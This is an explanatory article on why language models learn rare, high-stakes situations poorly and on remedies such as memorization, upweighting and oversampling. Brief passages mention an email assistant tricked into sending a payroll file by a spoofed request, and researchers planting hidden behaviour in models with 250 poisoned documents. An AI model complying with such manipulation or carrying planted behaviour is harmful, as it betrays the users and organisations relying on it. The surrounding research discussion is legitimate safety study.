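# How AI models learn rare but high-stakes situations

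## Why frequency in training data and importance come apart

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. It learns well what appears often in that text and less reliably what appears rarely. Some rare situations matter a great deal, such as a gas leak, a con artist's message, or a person planning suicide. The *stakes* of a situation are how much harm follows if the model handles it wrongly. Researchers disagree about how well models learn rare, high-stakes situations and how training should address them.

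The *base rate* of a situation is how often it occurs among all the cases a model encounters, so one emergency in 10,000 conversations is a base rate of 0.01%. The *long tail* is the many situations that are individually rare but together make up a sizeable part of the data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) traces the tail to the shape of web text, where a small fraction of facts appears very often and most appear rarely. The survey covers knowledge such as rare diseases, local statutes and the holidays of less-documented regions. Errors about much of this knowledge are harmless. Emergencies are in the same tail, and frequency alone doesn't distinguish them from trivia.

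### What the average leaves out

Training uses a score called the *loss*. For each word in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training program then uses the gradient to shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this step a vast number of times.

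Sort the examples by situation, and the average splits into parts:

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here p is the share of the data that a situation takes up and L is the average loss on that situation. The gradient splits in the same way, so a situation's influence on the model is the product of how often it appears and how much an adjustment can reduce its loss. The formula has no term for harm, so a wrong word in a soup recipe adds as much loss as a wrong word in a dosage instruction if the model gave the right word the same probability in both.

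Badhe and colleagues write that the expected update from a rare fact is proportional to the fact's share of the training text. They add that such updates arrive sparsely and erratically, and that later updates from common material often overwrite them. If one conversation in 10,000 involves an emergency, a training batch of 1,000 conversations contains no emergency about nine times in ten.

The other factor, how much the loss can be reduced, can also work against rare cases. A model can often do acceptably on a rare fact with a generic guess. The survey's example is a model that guesses "peasant" for anyone born in eighteenth-century France. Similarly, most of a message about a heart attack reads like a message about indigestion. A model that predicts the shared words well has little loss left to reduce, even though the few remaining words determine whether the reply sends somebody to hospital.

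This argument applies when situations compete for room in the model or for training time. If one setting of the model's parameters minimized the loss on every situation at once, each situation's share of the training data would not matter. Larger models have more room, and Badhe and colleagues cite research in which greater scale reduced the loss of rare knowledge. Minimizing average loss therefore creates a pressure against learning rare situations, but only experiments can determine how strongly it affects a given model.

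Developers can also account for harm after the first round of training on text. They usually train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, and whoever designs the reward can penalize a dangerous mistake more than a trivial one. But they have to do this deliberately. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, still had to recommend building expected harm into the reward, because a wrong commitment in the clinic does far more harm than a suggestion to consult further. The reward also usually comes from a small set of examples that, according to Badhe and colleagues, leans heavily towards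 common cases.

### One emergency in ten thousand

Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are emergencies, and makes a mistake in 10% of the emergencies and 10% of the other conversations. Suppose also that a missed emergency does 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

| | Ordinary conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 999,900 | 100 |
| Share of the data | 99.99% | 0.01% |
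| Mistakes | 99,990 | 10 |
| Cost of one mistake | 1 | 5,000 |
| Total harm | 99,990 | 50,000 |
| Share of the harm | 67% | 33% |

Emergencies make up 0.01% of the data but account for a third of the harm. The 10% error rate is arbitrary, since any rate gives the same shares as long as it is equal for both kinds of case.

Because the overall error rate is an average over conversations, it falls from 10% to 9.999% whether the developer eliminates all ten missed emergencies or ten ordinary mistakes. Eliminating the missed emergencies reduces the harm by a third, while eliminating ten ordinary mistakes reduces it by less than a hundredth of one percent.

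Equal error rates are a generous assumption for a rare situation. If the model misses 30% of emergencies and errs in 10% of ordinary conversations, emergencies account for 60% of the harm. Their share depends just as much on how harmful a missed emergency is relative to an ordinary error, which nobody can judge precisely. With equal error rates, emergencies account for about 5% of the harm if a missed one is 500 times as harmful, and 83% if it is 50,000 times as harmful.

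### A hazard, a manipulator and a user in crisis

Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Nearly all questions people ask a chatbot about stains involve no danger, but it meets the same hazard when somebody asks how to get a stain out of a carpet and mentions in passing that water has reached the socket.

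Manipulation differs from a hazard like a wet socket because somebody designs it to look ordinary. For example, an AI assistant that sorts a company's email might receive a request for the payroll file that appears to come from the director. Most messages from the director are genuine, so a model that has learned the common pattern has learned to comply, and the manipulator is counting on that.

OpenAI has published estimates for the third case, a user in crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company warned that these estimates might change materially. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot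 mental health crisis* calculated that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the user count had passed 900 million by February 2026, but gave no new rate. If the old rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports an independent count based on running a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% touched on mental health in any way. Neither figure is a rate of suicidal planning specifically, but the 23-fold difference shows how much a base rate depends on the definition used.

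Rarity makes such cases hard to detect as well as hard to learn. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 100 of them emergencies, a detector that catches 99% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. OpenAI gives the similar example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

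High-stakes situations are also rare in tests. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined health benchmarks and found that 73 queries (0.39%) mentioned suicidal ideation and 36 (0.19%) mentioned self-harm. A model that failed all of these queries would lose at most about 0.6 percentage points on the overall score. Only nine of the 73 suicidal ideation queries came from benchmarks built on conversation, which is how people in crisis encounter a chatbot.

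### Representation, readout and probe

Poor performance on a rare situation can arise in different parts of a model. Each layer of the network turns the input into a long list of numbers, and these lists make up the model's internal activity. A *representation* of a concept is a pattern in that activity that marks the concept as present. The *readout* is the step that turns the internal representation into an output. In an image classifier, it is the last layer, which assigns the label, and in a language model, it is the step that chooses the next word.

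Philosophers define representation more or less strictly. On the loosest concept that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, whether or not anything uses the information. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Harding (2023) also requires that the model use the information for its task and that the state be capable of being wrong. The looser definition has the practical advantage of leaving open whether a model uses what it represents, whereas the stricter one requires use.

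The standard tool for finding representations is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test whether a concept can be read from it. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, such as hazardous and harmless messages, runs them through the model without changing it, and records the activity h at one layer. The probe then learns weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for hazardous messages and low for harmless ones. The researcher tests the probe on new examples. This simple formula is appealing, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains, because a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two groups, so success suggests that the model itself did the hard part of separating them. Probes began as a diagnostic tool, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and developers have since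 adapted them to monitor for high-stakes conversations.

### Four tests of a robust representation

A representation that people can depend on in an emergency has to pass four tests.

The concept must be *readable*, meaning that a probe can find it in the model's activity. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

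The pattern a model uses to represent a rare situation must be separable from its patterns for other concepts. A pattern that marks a user in crisis is of little use if it also appears for sad songs, crime fiction and research on suicide prevention. Separation is difficult because models store more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition), so patterns overlap. A model's behavior offers indirect evidence of how well it separates them. In December 2025 tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects close to suicide and self-harm, and responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk.

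It must *hold up in unfamiliar settings*. One way to check is to leave a whole type of case out of the probe's training and then test on that type, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* does with types of error. Another is to change the format, as Anthropic did when it moved from single messages to longer conversations. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time with single messages and in 86% of the longer scenarios. Part of the drop may come from stricter marking, since the longer test also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. But longer conversations are also difficult because a request can look ordinary alone and alarming beside an earlier message, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes.

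Finally, the model must act on the information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that probing gives evidence only that information is present. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the pattern that encodes it and see whether the output changes as expected.

A model's internal activity can distinguish hazards that its written answers miss. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Physicians had labeled 144 of the cases as hazards, including anaphylaxis, overdose and obstetric emergencies. A probe on the model's activity distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

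The gap is real but smaller than those two numbers suggest. AUROC and detection rate measure different things, so subtracting one from the other means little. The keyword program that scored the answers also missed some good ones, such as those that advised contacting the patient's doctor but did not address the patient directly. A better program raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. The mix of cases also inflated the probe's AUROC. Hazards made up 132 of the 200 cases that a physician wrote for the study but only 12 of the 200 real patient messages, so a probe that could only tell written cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 83%. Still, even by the better program's count, the model missed more than a quarter of the hazards, while its activity contained a good deal of information about them.

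In other experiments, too, models recognized the relevant information but did not act on it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) studied models that answer from retrieved documents, some of which contradict each other. Probes could detect danger from the models' internal activity, and the models directed two to four times as much attention to words such as "however" and "conflicting" in dangerous cases as in safe ones, yet they still produced unsafe answers. Attention to a word does not prove that the word shaped the answer. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, models named the correct next clinical step in their reasoning but did not follow it in their final decision on 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model.

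A chatbot can also respond correctly in obvious cases without reliably recognizing when someone is at risk. If it offers a helpline number whenever the word "suicide" appears, it will help many people who say they are suicidal, but it will also give the number to a historian writing about Seneca's suicide. It will miss someone who says only that they have found a new home for their dog and won't be needing their flat.

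### Five views and three questions

Researchers propose different remedies. Some think a few good examples are enough, because a model that has read widely can connect them to concepts it already has. Others would give rare situations heavier weights or a larger share of the training data, because otherwise common situations will dominate the average. A third group would correct the readout and leave the features alone, because they think the information is already in the model. Others doubt that ordinary data contain the worst cases at all, and want developers to produce such cases deliberately by searching for failures or simulating them. Some researchers would also teach a model the reasons for good behavior, which they expect to transfer to situations that no example covered.

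Researchers disagree about whether learning a rare situation depends on the number of examples or on their share of the data. They also disagree about whether a model that mishandles such a situation lacks the concept or has it but doesn't use it, and about whether training on mild or simulated cases carries over to severe real ones.

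## The view that a few examples are enough

A model can learn a situation that appears only once in its training data by memorizing it. *Memorization* here means getting a training example right only because it was in the training data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2019) argued that memorizing rare situations is often necessary, and that a model that doesn't memorize them will make more mistakes on new cases than one that does. Textbooks usually treat memorization as the opposite of learning, because a model that has memorized its examples may do badly on new ones. If Feldman's argument holds for emergencies, developers need at least one example of each kind, not thousands, and must avoid training methods that prevent memorization.

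### Feldman's long-tail theory

Feldman treats a population as a mixture of many subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species from different angles and against different backgrounds. All members of a subgroup have the same correct label, and nobody knows in advance how common any subgroup is.

The training data are a random sample of n examples. If there are many subgroups, some will appear in the sample exactly once, and Feldman calls such an example a *singleton*. Its subgroup may turn up again fairly often or almost never. We cannot tell which from one example, but we can estimate how often such subgroups appear on average.

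If a subgroup's true frequency is α, the chance that it appears exactly once is n·α·(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, because one draw has to hit it and the other n − 1 have to miss. Weighting every possible frequency by this chance gives the expected true frequency of a singleton's subgroup, τ₁:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

E stands for the average over the frequencies that a subgroup might have. The theorem then follows from a simple observation. A model that gives a singleton the wrong label will also be wrong about future members of the same subgroup, and these make up an expected share τ₁ of all future cases. Therefore:

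error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The lowest achievable error is the best any learner could do with the same data. It is usually above zero because some subgroups never appear in the sample.

Feldman calculates how much error a model adds by not fitting singletons, which are examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. The calculation uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. In a problem with ten classes, a model that doesn't fit the singletons ends up about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

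The theorem requires the model to label singletons correctly. The model needs to memorize a singleton's label only if it can't infer the label from the other data. A language model that has already learned what gas smells like may not need to memorize that a message about the smell is urgent.

The argument so far treats all members of a subgroup as identical, but two people reporting a gas leak will use different words. Feldman therefore adds an assumption called *coupling*, which is that a model's answer for one member of a subgroup tends to match its answers for the others. When coupling is weak, failing to fit a singleton adds less error, so memorizing it helps less. A program that copies the label of the nearest training example has complete coupling if the members of a subgroup are closer to each other than to anything else. Feldman expects neural networks to behave similarly.

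Training on a wide range of text should help a language model learn from few examples. If its internal activity is already similar for all messages about gas leaks, one labeled message could settle the answer for the rest. This is the strongest argument that a few examples are enough, but it depends on coupling, which is an assumption of the theory.

### A thousand messages

In a small example adapted from one of Feldman's, a model has to learn to sort messages into two classes from 1,000 messages. Half of all messages belong to kinds that recur fairly often, and the other half to kinds that almost never recur.

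| | Recurring kinds | One-off kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of all messages | 50% | 50% |
| Kinds expected to appear exactly once | 184 | 500 |

The training data should contain about 684 singletons, of which 27% come from recurring kinds. The expected frequency of a singleton's kind is therefore about 270 in a million (27% of 1 in 1,000 plus 73% of 1 in 1,000,000). If the model guesses at random on every singleton, it gets half of them, or 342, wrong. This adds 342 × 0.00027, or about 9 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of 34%.

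Almost all of that added error comes from the 184 recurring kinds. A model could ignore the other 500 singletons and lose almost no accuracy if it could recognize them as one-offs. It can't do that after seeing each kind only once, so it has to memorize all 684. If every message came from a one-off kind, misclassifying all the singletons would add only about 0.1 points. Memorization is worthwhile when kinds that occur about once per training set make up a good share of the cases.

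Feldman's theorem counts every mistake equally. It can be extended to unequal stakes, a step that Feldman does not take, by multiplying the cost of each unfitted singleton by the harm s that a mistake on it would do:

added harm ≥ τ₁ × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

In the example, failing to fit an ordinary singleton, with s = 1, causes 270 units of harm per million messages. Failing to fit an emergency, with s = 5,000 as before, causes 1.35 million units, about four times the harm of all 342,000 ordinary mistakes that even the best learner would make in a million messages.

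But this gives a kind of emergency the same expected frequency as any other singleton, and emergencies are probably rarer. If they all belong to the one-off kinds, each unfitted emergency adds a loss of 5,000 units per million messages, which is still about 19 times the loss from an ordinary singleton. High stakes can therefore justify memorizing an example when its frequency alone would not. Memorizing can't help with emergencies that never appeared in the training data, and in this example 99.9% of the one-off kinds never appear.

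### Tests on images and text

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They gave each training example a memorization score:

memorization score = P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it)

An example scores 1 if models always get it right when trained on it and never get it right otherwise. Removing examples one at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given example with those that were not. Comparing the same two groups on a test image gives the training image's *influence* on that test image.

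On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random reduced it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, partly because a random third of the images also includes many memorized ones.

In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image substantially improved accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Training without the memorized images in these pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%.

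Feldman's theory predicts this pattern, since each memorized example helps with a few similar cases and hardly anything else. But where the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs looked alike but mostly came from different sets.

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) ran similar tests on three language tasks with DistilBERT, a small language model. The examples with the highest memorization scores tended to be unusual. In film reviews, the most memorized negative sentences contained more positive phrases than negative sentences usually do. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a highly memorized example depended on knowing that an iPod is an mp3 player, a pairing that appeared only once in the training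 data. Removing the most memorized 30% of the film-review sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70.

Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report in *SoK* that several researchers have found these approximations to be poor, especially in large networks. This doesn't affect Zheng and Jiang's accuracy comparison, because they retrained the model for it.

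These experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots, but the 2020 scores remain a reference measure. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses them to check a method that needs less computation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the scores can miss memorization. If two training examples are nearly identical, removing one makes little difference because the other remains, so both get low scores even if the model has memorized them. A low score on an emergency is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything general about emergencies.

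The theory predicts that limits on memorization hurt rare cases most. Feldman considers a model that can memorize only half as strongly as it needs to. For a population of 5,000 subgroups, this limit adds 1.5 points of error when there are 50,000 examples, but 3.5 points when the population is poorly represented, with only 10,000. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) develops this prediction for training that protects privacy by restricting how much any one example can change the model. In its mathematical model, recognizing unusual examples depends on memorization, so the restriction especially hurts performance on them.

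It is less certain how far the results apply to large language models. Image classifiers are usually trained on the same data many times, whereas a large language model may be trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it may be more prone to the overwriting of rare facts that Badhe and colleagues describe. A developer can counter this by repeating a chosen example, but then the model is no longer learning from a single exposure.

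### Whether a memorized label amounts to a concept

The main objection to this view is that a model could memorize a label without learning the concept behind it. It could memorize that one message about a carpet stain and a wet socket is dangerous without forming any representation of electrical hazards. It might then miss the danger in a message about a hair dryer beside a full bath. In Feldman's terms, the coupling between the two messages would be too weak.

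Memorization may even keep a model from learning the concept. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, point out that neural networks often learn a simple rule that fits most examples and memorize the exceptions. Once the training loss reaches zero, training no longer pushes the model toward a better rule. The email assistant from the earlier example could memorize the few fraudulent messages in its training data, handle every training message correctly, and still comply with the next fraudulent request.

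In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A training method designed to reduce memorization had its largest effect on the exceptions, such as waterbirds over land, and they link the reduced memorization to better performance on such groups. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which concerns subgroups whose labels can't be worked out from the rest of the data. In Waterbirds, a model can learn a better rule, which is to classify by the bird rather than the background. A rare emergency may resemble either case, depending on whether the rest of the training data contain enough to identify the danger.

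*Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) reports that, in some settings, learning from a single relevant example requires a model to store a large amount of information about it, most of it irrelevant to the task. For example, a model that has learned about overdoses from one message may have stored the sender's spelling mistakes as well as the dose.

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) offers the best reply to the objection. It shows that a model can sometimes correctly combine memorized pieces it never saw together. A model that memorized one example with a rare feature and another with a different rare feature could then handle a case that contains both.

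Their theorem concerns a linear model in which each feature has a weight. The correct output is the sum of the weights of the features present, each added or subtracted, plus some noise. A few features are common, most are rare, and there are more features than training examples. Training selects the setting with the smallest weights overall among those that best fit the training data.

The proof works because most examples contain at most one rare feature. Suppose the model has learned from examples without rare features that two common features have weights 2 and 3. If an example containing both of them and one rare feature has an output of 12, the rare feature's weight must be 7. If the model learns from another example that a second rare feature has a weight of 4, it can predict that the two rare features together contribute 11, although it has never seen the combination. Without noise,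 the model exactly recovers the weights of nearly all the features in the training data. With noise, the expected squared error on a combination of t features seen once each is at most about t times the noise variance, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The noisy version also requires the frequencies of rare features to fall off more steeply, so that two of them seldom appear in the same example.

Zhou and colleagues then trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits. Low digits were common in the 32,000 training examples and nines were rare. Every test example contained at least one nine, taken from a handwriting sample the network had not seen, and most of the test combinations had never appeared in training. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, but a network that mixed the three images from its first layer did much worse.

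In a further experiment with even rarer examples, the researchers took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and put each into exactly one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. The networks that processed images separately had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18 when they could memorize freely. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization, raised these losses to between 0.64 and 2.87 but raised the training losses only slightly. The network that mixed the images had a test loss of about 23 even without weight decay, although it fitted its training data almost perfectly.

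Memorization therefore helped only networks whose design already separated the parts of the problem. The researchers built in that separation by hand, but a chatbot receives messages that no one has divided into separate hazards. The Omniglot test also reused the ten images that the networks had memorized. It showed that they could combine a familiar item with another one, but not that they could recognize a new drawing of a character they had seen once. The test with nines did use new drawings, but the networks had usually seen more than one nine. In an emergency, it is often difficult to recognize the same danger when it is described in new words.

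Sums are also an easy kind of composition, since each part contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Dangers often interact. For example, bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them releases toxic gas, which can't be predicted by adding up their separate effects. Zhou and colleagues note that their experiments cover only small networks, and that memorization can hurt composition when a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one.

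The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorized facts in which an arbitrary token stood for the relation between two things, and then received further training on what the token meant. They could generalize from a single memorized association, so something a model learns by rote can become useful later, but the models needed the further training to learn the token's meaning.

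*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) studied how models reason step by step. Correct steps relied more on memorized material than incorrect ones did when the problems were familiar, but the reverse was true when the problems had unusual content. This suggests that the models applied familiar patterns that did not fit. They would be prone to this kind of error in an emergency that resembles an everyday question.

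### Rare examples and wrong labels

Memorization scores can't be used to tell useful rare examples from mislabeled ones, because both have labels that are hard to predict from the other data and so both score high. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that some memorized examples don't improve accuracy on new cases, either because they are noise or because nothing like them appears in the test data.

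Under Feldman's theory, a model should fit a singleton as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other label, even though the model will sometimes memorize a mistake. The penalty for not fitting is multiplied by the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. If there are two possible labels and the given one has a 90% chance of being right, the margin is 80 percentage points, and the 270 units in the earlier example become 216.

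When some mistakes do much more harm than others, fitting the most likely label can be the wrong policy. Suppose a singleton is labeled "harmless" with the same 90% chance of being right, and a missed emergency does 5,000 units of harm while a false alarm does 1. Treating such messages as harmless then leads to an expected 500 units of harm per message, compared with 0.9 for treating them as emergencies. Memorizing the label would be justified only if it had less than about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. Feldman's theorem doesn't cover this case because it is about minimizing the number of mistakes.

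*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing theories for treating valid rare examples and errors as the same thing. It describes signs that could help separate them. Small, deliberately misleading changes to the input are less likely to change a model's answer on a valid rare example, and separately trained models are more likely to agree about it. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that valid and noisy examples also behave differently during training. At best, these signs show that an example is probably valid or probably an error, so relying on them alone is risky for rare emergencies.

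Needing only a few hundred chosen emergencies is an advantage because a developer can have experts check the labels. Nobody can check all the web text used in pretraining, where a few bad examples can also be enough. Researchers have planted hidden behavior in language models with only 250 documents.

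## The view that rare situations must count for more in training

Because training minimizes average loss, a developer who wants a model to learn emergencies can change what goes into the average by multiplying the loss on rare, high-stakes examples, showing those examples more often, or writing new ones. The best argument for doing so is that ordinary training minimizes average loss when the goal is to minimize harm. In the earlier example of a million conversations, giving each emergency a weight of 5,000, to match the harm of missing one, makes the weighted average of mistakes proportional to total harm, so reducing that average also reduces harm. Weighting may also affect which concepts a model represents at all.

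### How a small network allots its dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions than there were features, and then to rebuild the list. A feature here is any property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph of a dog. In the artificial data, each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into h = Wx and rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The loss is:

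L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and examples

Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i, and the researchers chose it by hand.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

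Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Storing a feature reduces its error, but if its direction overlaps with another feature's, the presence of one interferes with the reconstruction of the other. Sparse features seldom occur together, so they interfere less, and the ReLU step can filter out some of the remaining interference.

The smallest version has two features and one dimension, so we can work out its losses by hand. Let q be the chance that a feature is present, and let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I.

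| What happens to the second feature | Loss |
|---|---|
| The network drops it | I × (q/3 − q²/4) |
| It shares the dimension, pointing the opposite way | (1 + I) × q²/6 |
| It gets the dimension and the network drops the first | q/3 − q²/4 |

Sharing causes errors only when both features are present, so its loss depends on q². If each feature is present 10% of the time, dropping the second feature gives the lowest loss when I is below about 0.06, and sharing is best from there up to 17.5. Above 17.5, the second feature gets the dimension to itself. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the thresholds are about 0.005 and 198. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in trained networks, with sharp transitions between them.

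In this model, rarity makes a feature easy to store but unlikely to get its own direction. A rare hazard could therefore be readable but not separable, because its direction overlaps with those of other concepts (*entanglement*). To be separable, the hazard must have high importance, and the rarer the features are, the higher that importance has to be.

Ordinary training has no setting for a feature's importance. The nearest equivalent is how much the feature helps the model predict the next word. Upweighting an example only roughly imitates such a setting, because giving more weight to a message about a gas leak increases the importance of everything in it, including the greeting and the spelling mistakes. Elhage and colleagues also caution that it is very unclear which of their results extend to real networks.

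### Weighting and oversampling

The simplest method is *loss weighting*, which multiplies the loss on each example by a weight w that depends on the kind of situation:

weighted loss = average of w × L

*Oversampling* leaves the loss alone and changes how often training draws each kind of example. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) describes it as, in effect, duplicating the rare data w times. A common version sets the share of kind i using a *temperature* τ:

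share of kind i = nᵢ^(1/τ) / (n₁^(1/τ) + n₂^(1/τ) + …)

Here nᵢ is the number of examples of that kind. A temperature of 1 keeps the original shares, and higher temperatures bring them closer to equal. With 100 emergencies and 999,900 ordinary conversations, a temperature of 2 raises the emergencies' share from 0.01% to 1%, a temperature of 5 raises it to 14%, and a temperature of about 13 raises it to a third.

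Many researchers treat weighting and oversampling as interchangeable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two give the same loss at any sampling temperature when each training step uses the whole dataset. The weight for each kind of example must equal its share after oversampling divided by its original share. In practice, training steps use small batches, and weighting then makes the gradient noisier than oversampling does.

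Most batches of 1,000 conversations contain no emergency. When one appears with a weight of 5,000, it makes up 83% of its batch's total weight, so the model barely learns to handle emergencies for many steps and then changes abruptly. Oversampling emergencies to the same overall share would put about 333 in every batch, each with ordinary weight. *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) describes the same contrast in a simpler setting, where large weights make the rare class's gradients huge while resampling leaves their size unchanged.

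Li and colleagues compared weighting with oversampling on translation from English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. The gradient's size varied more between batches with weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with oversampling (0.62). The model learned faster with oversampling, although both methods reached the same loss given enough training. When they paired Romanian with French, however, heavy oversampling made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

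They therefore proposed oversampling heavily at first and then returning to the original shares. In a test with eight languages, this raised BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, by 3.1 points for translation into the smallest languages and lowered it by 0.2 points for the largest. Constant oversampling did about as well on the smaller languages but was 1.5 points worse on the largest.

A natural way to set the weights is to divide by frequency, which would give emergencies a weight of 10,000. Dividing by the square root of the frequency would give them a weight of 100. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that the square root helped more consistently, while dividing by the frequency itself did not improve performance on some problems. But the experiments judged success by the original, unweighted loss, and a developer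 who cares about harm might accept a worse average in exchange for fewer missed emergencies.

*GradTail* (Chen, Casser and colleagues, 2022), a method from the driverless-car company Waymo, sets the weights automatically by comparing each example's gradient with the average gradient. If the two point in opposite directions, the example may be mislabeled or too noisy to learn. If they are roughly perpendicular, the model can learn the example without undoing what it has learned from typical ones, so the method gives the example more weight.

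Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.8% to 77.2% with weights of at most 3. In an artificial problem with 10,000 common and 400 uncommon points, the method found a better boundary between the two classes but lowered overall accuracy because it misclassified more of the common class. The method can pick out examples that are rare and learnable, but it cannot identify which of them are dangerous.

### What a weight of 5,000 does to the data

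With a weight of 5,000, the 100 emergencies count as much as 500,000 ordinary conversations, or a third of the total. That matches their share of the harm, but it means that a third of what the model learns from comes from 100 messages. Statisticians measure the cost with the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would have the same random error, assuming all examples vary by the same amount.

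| Weight on each emergency | Emergencies' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 510,000 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 12,000 |
| 5,000 | 33% | 900 |
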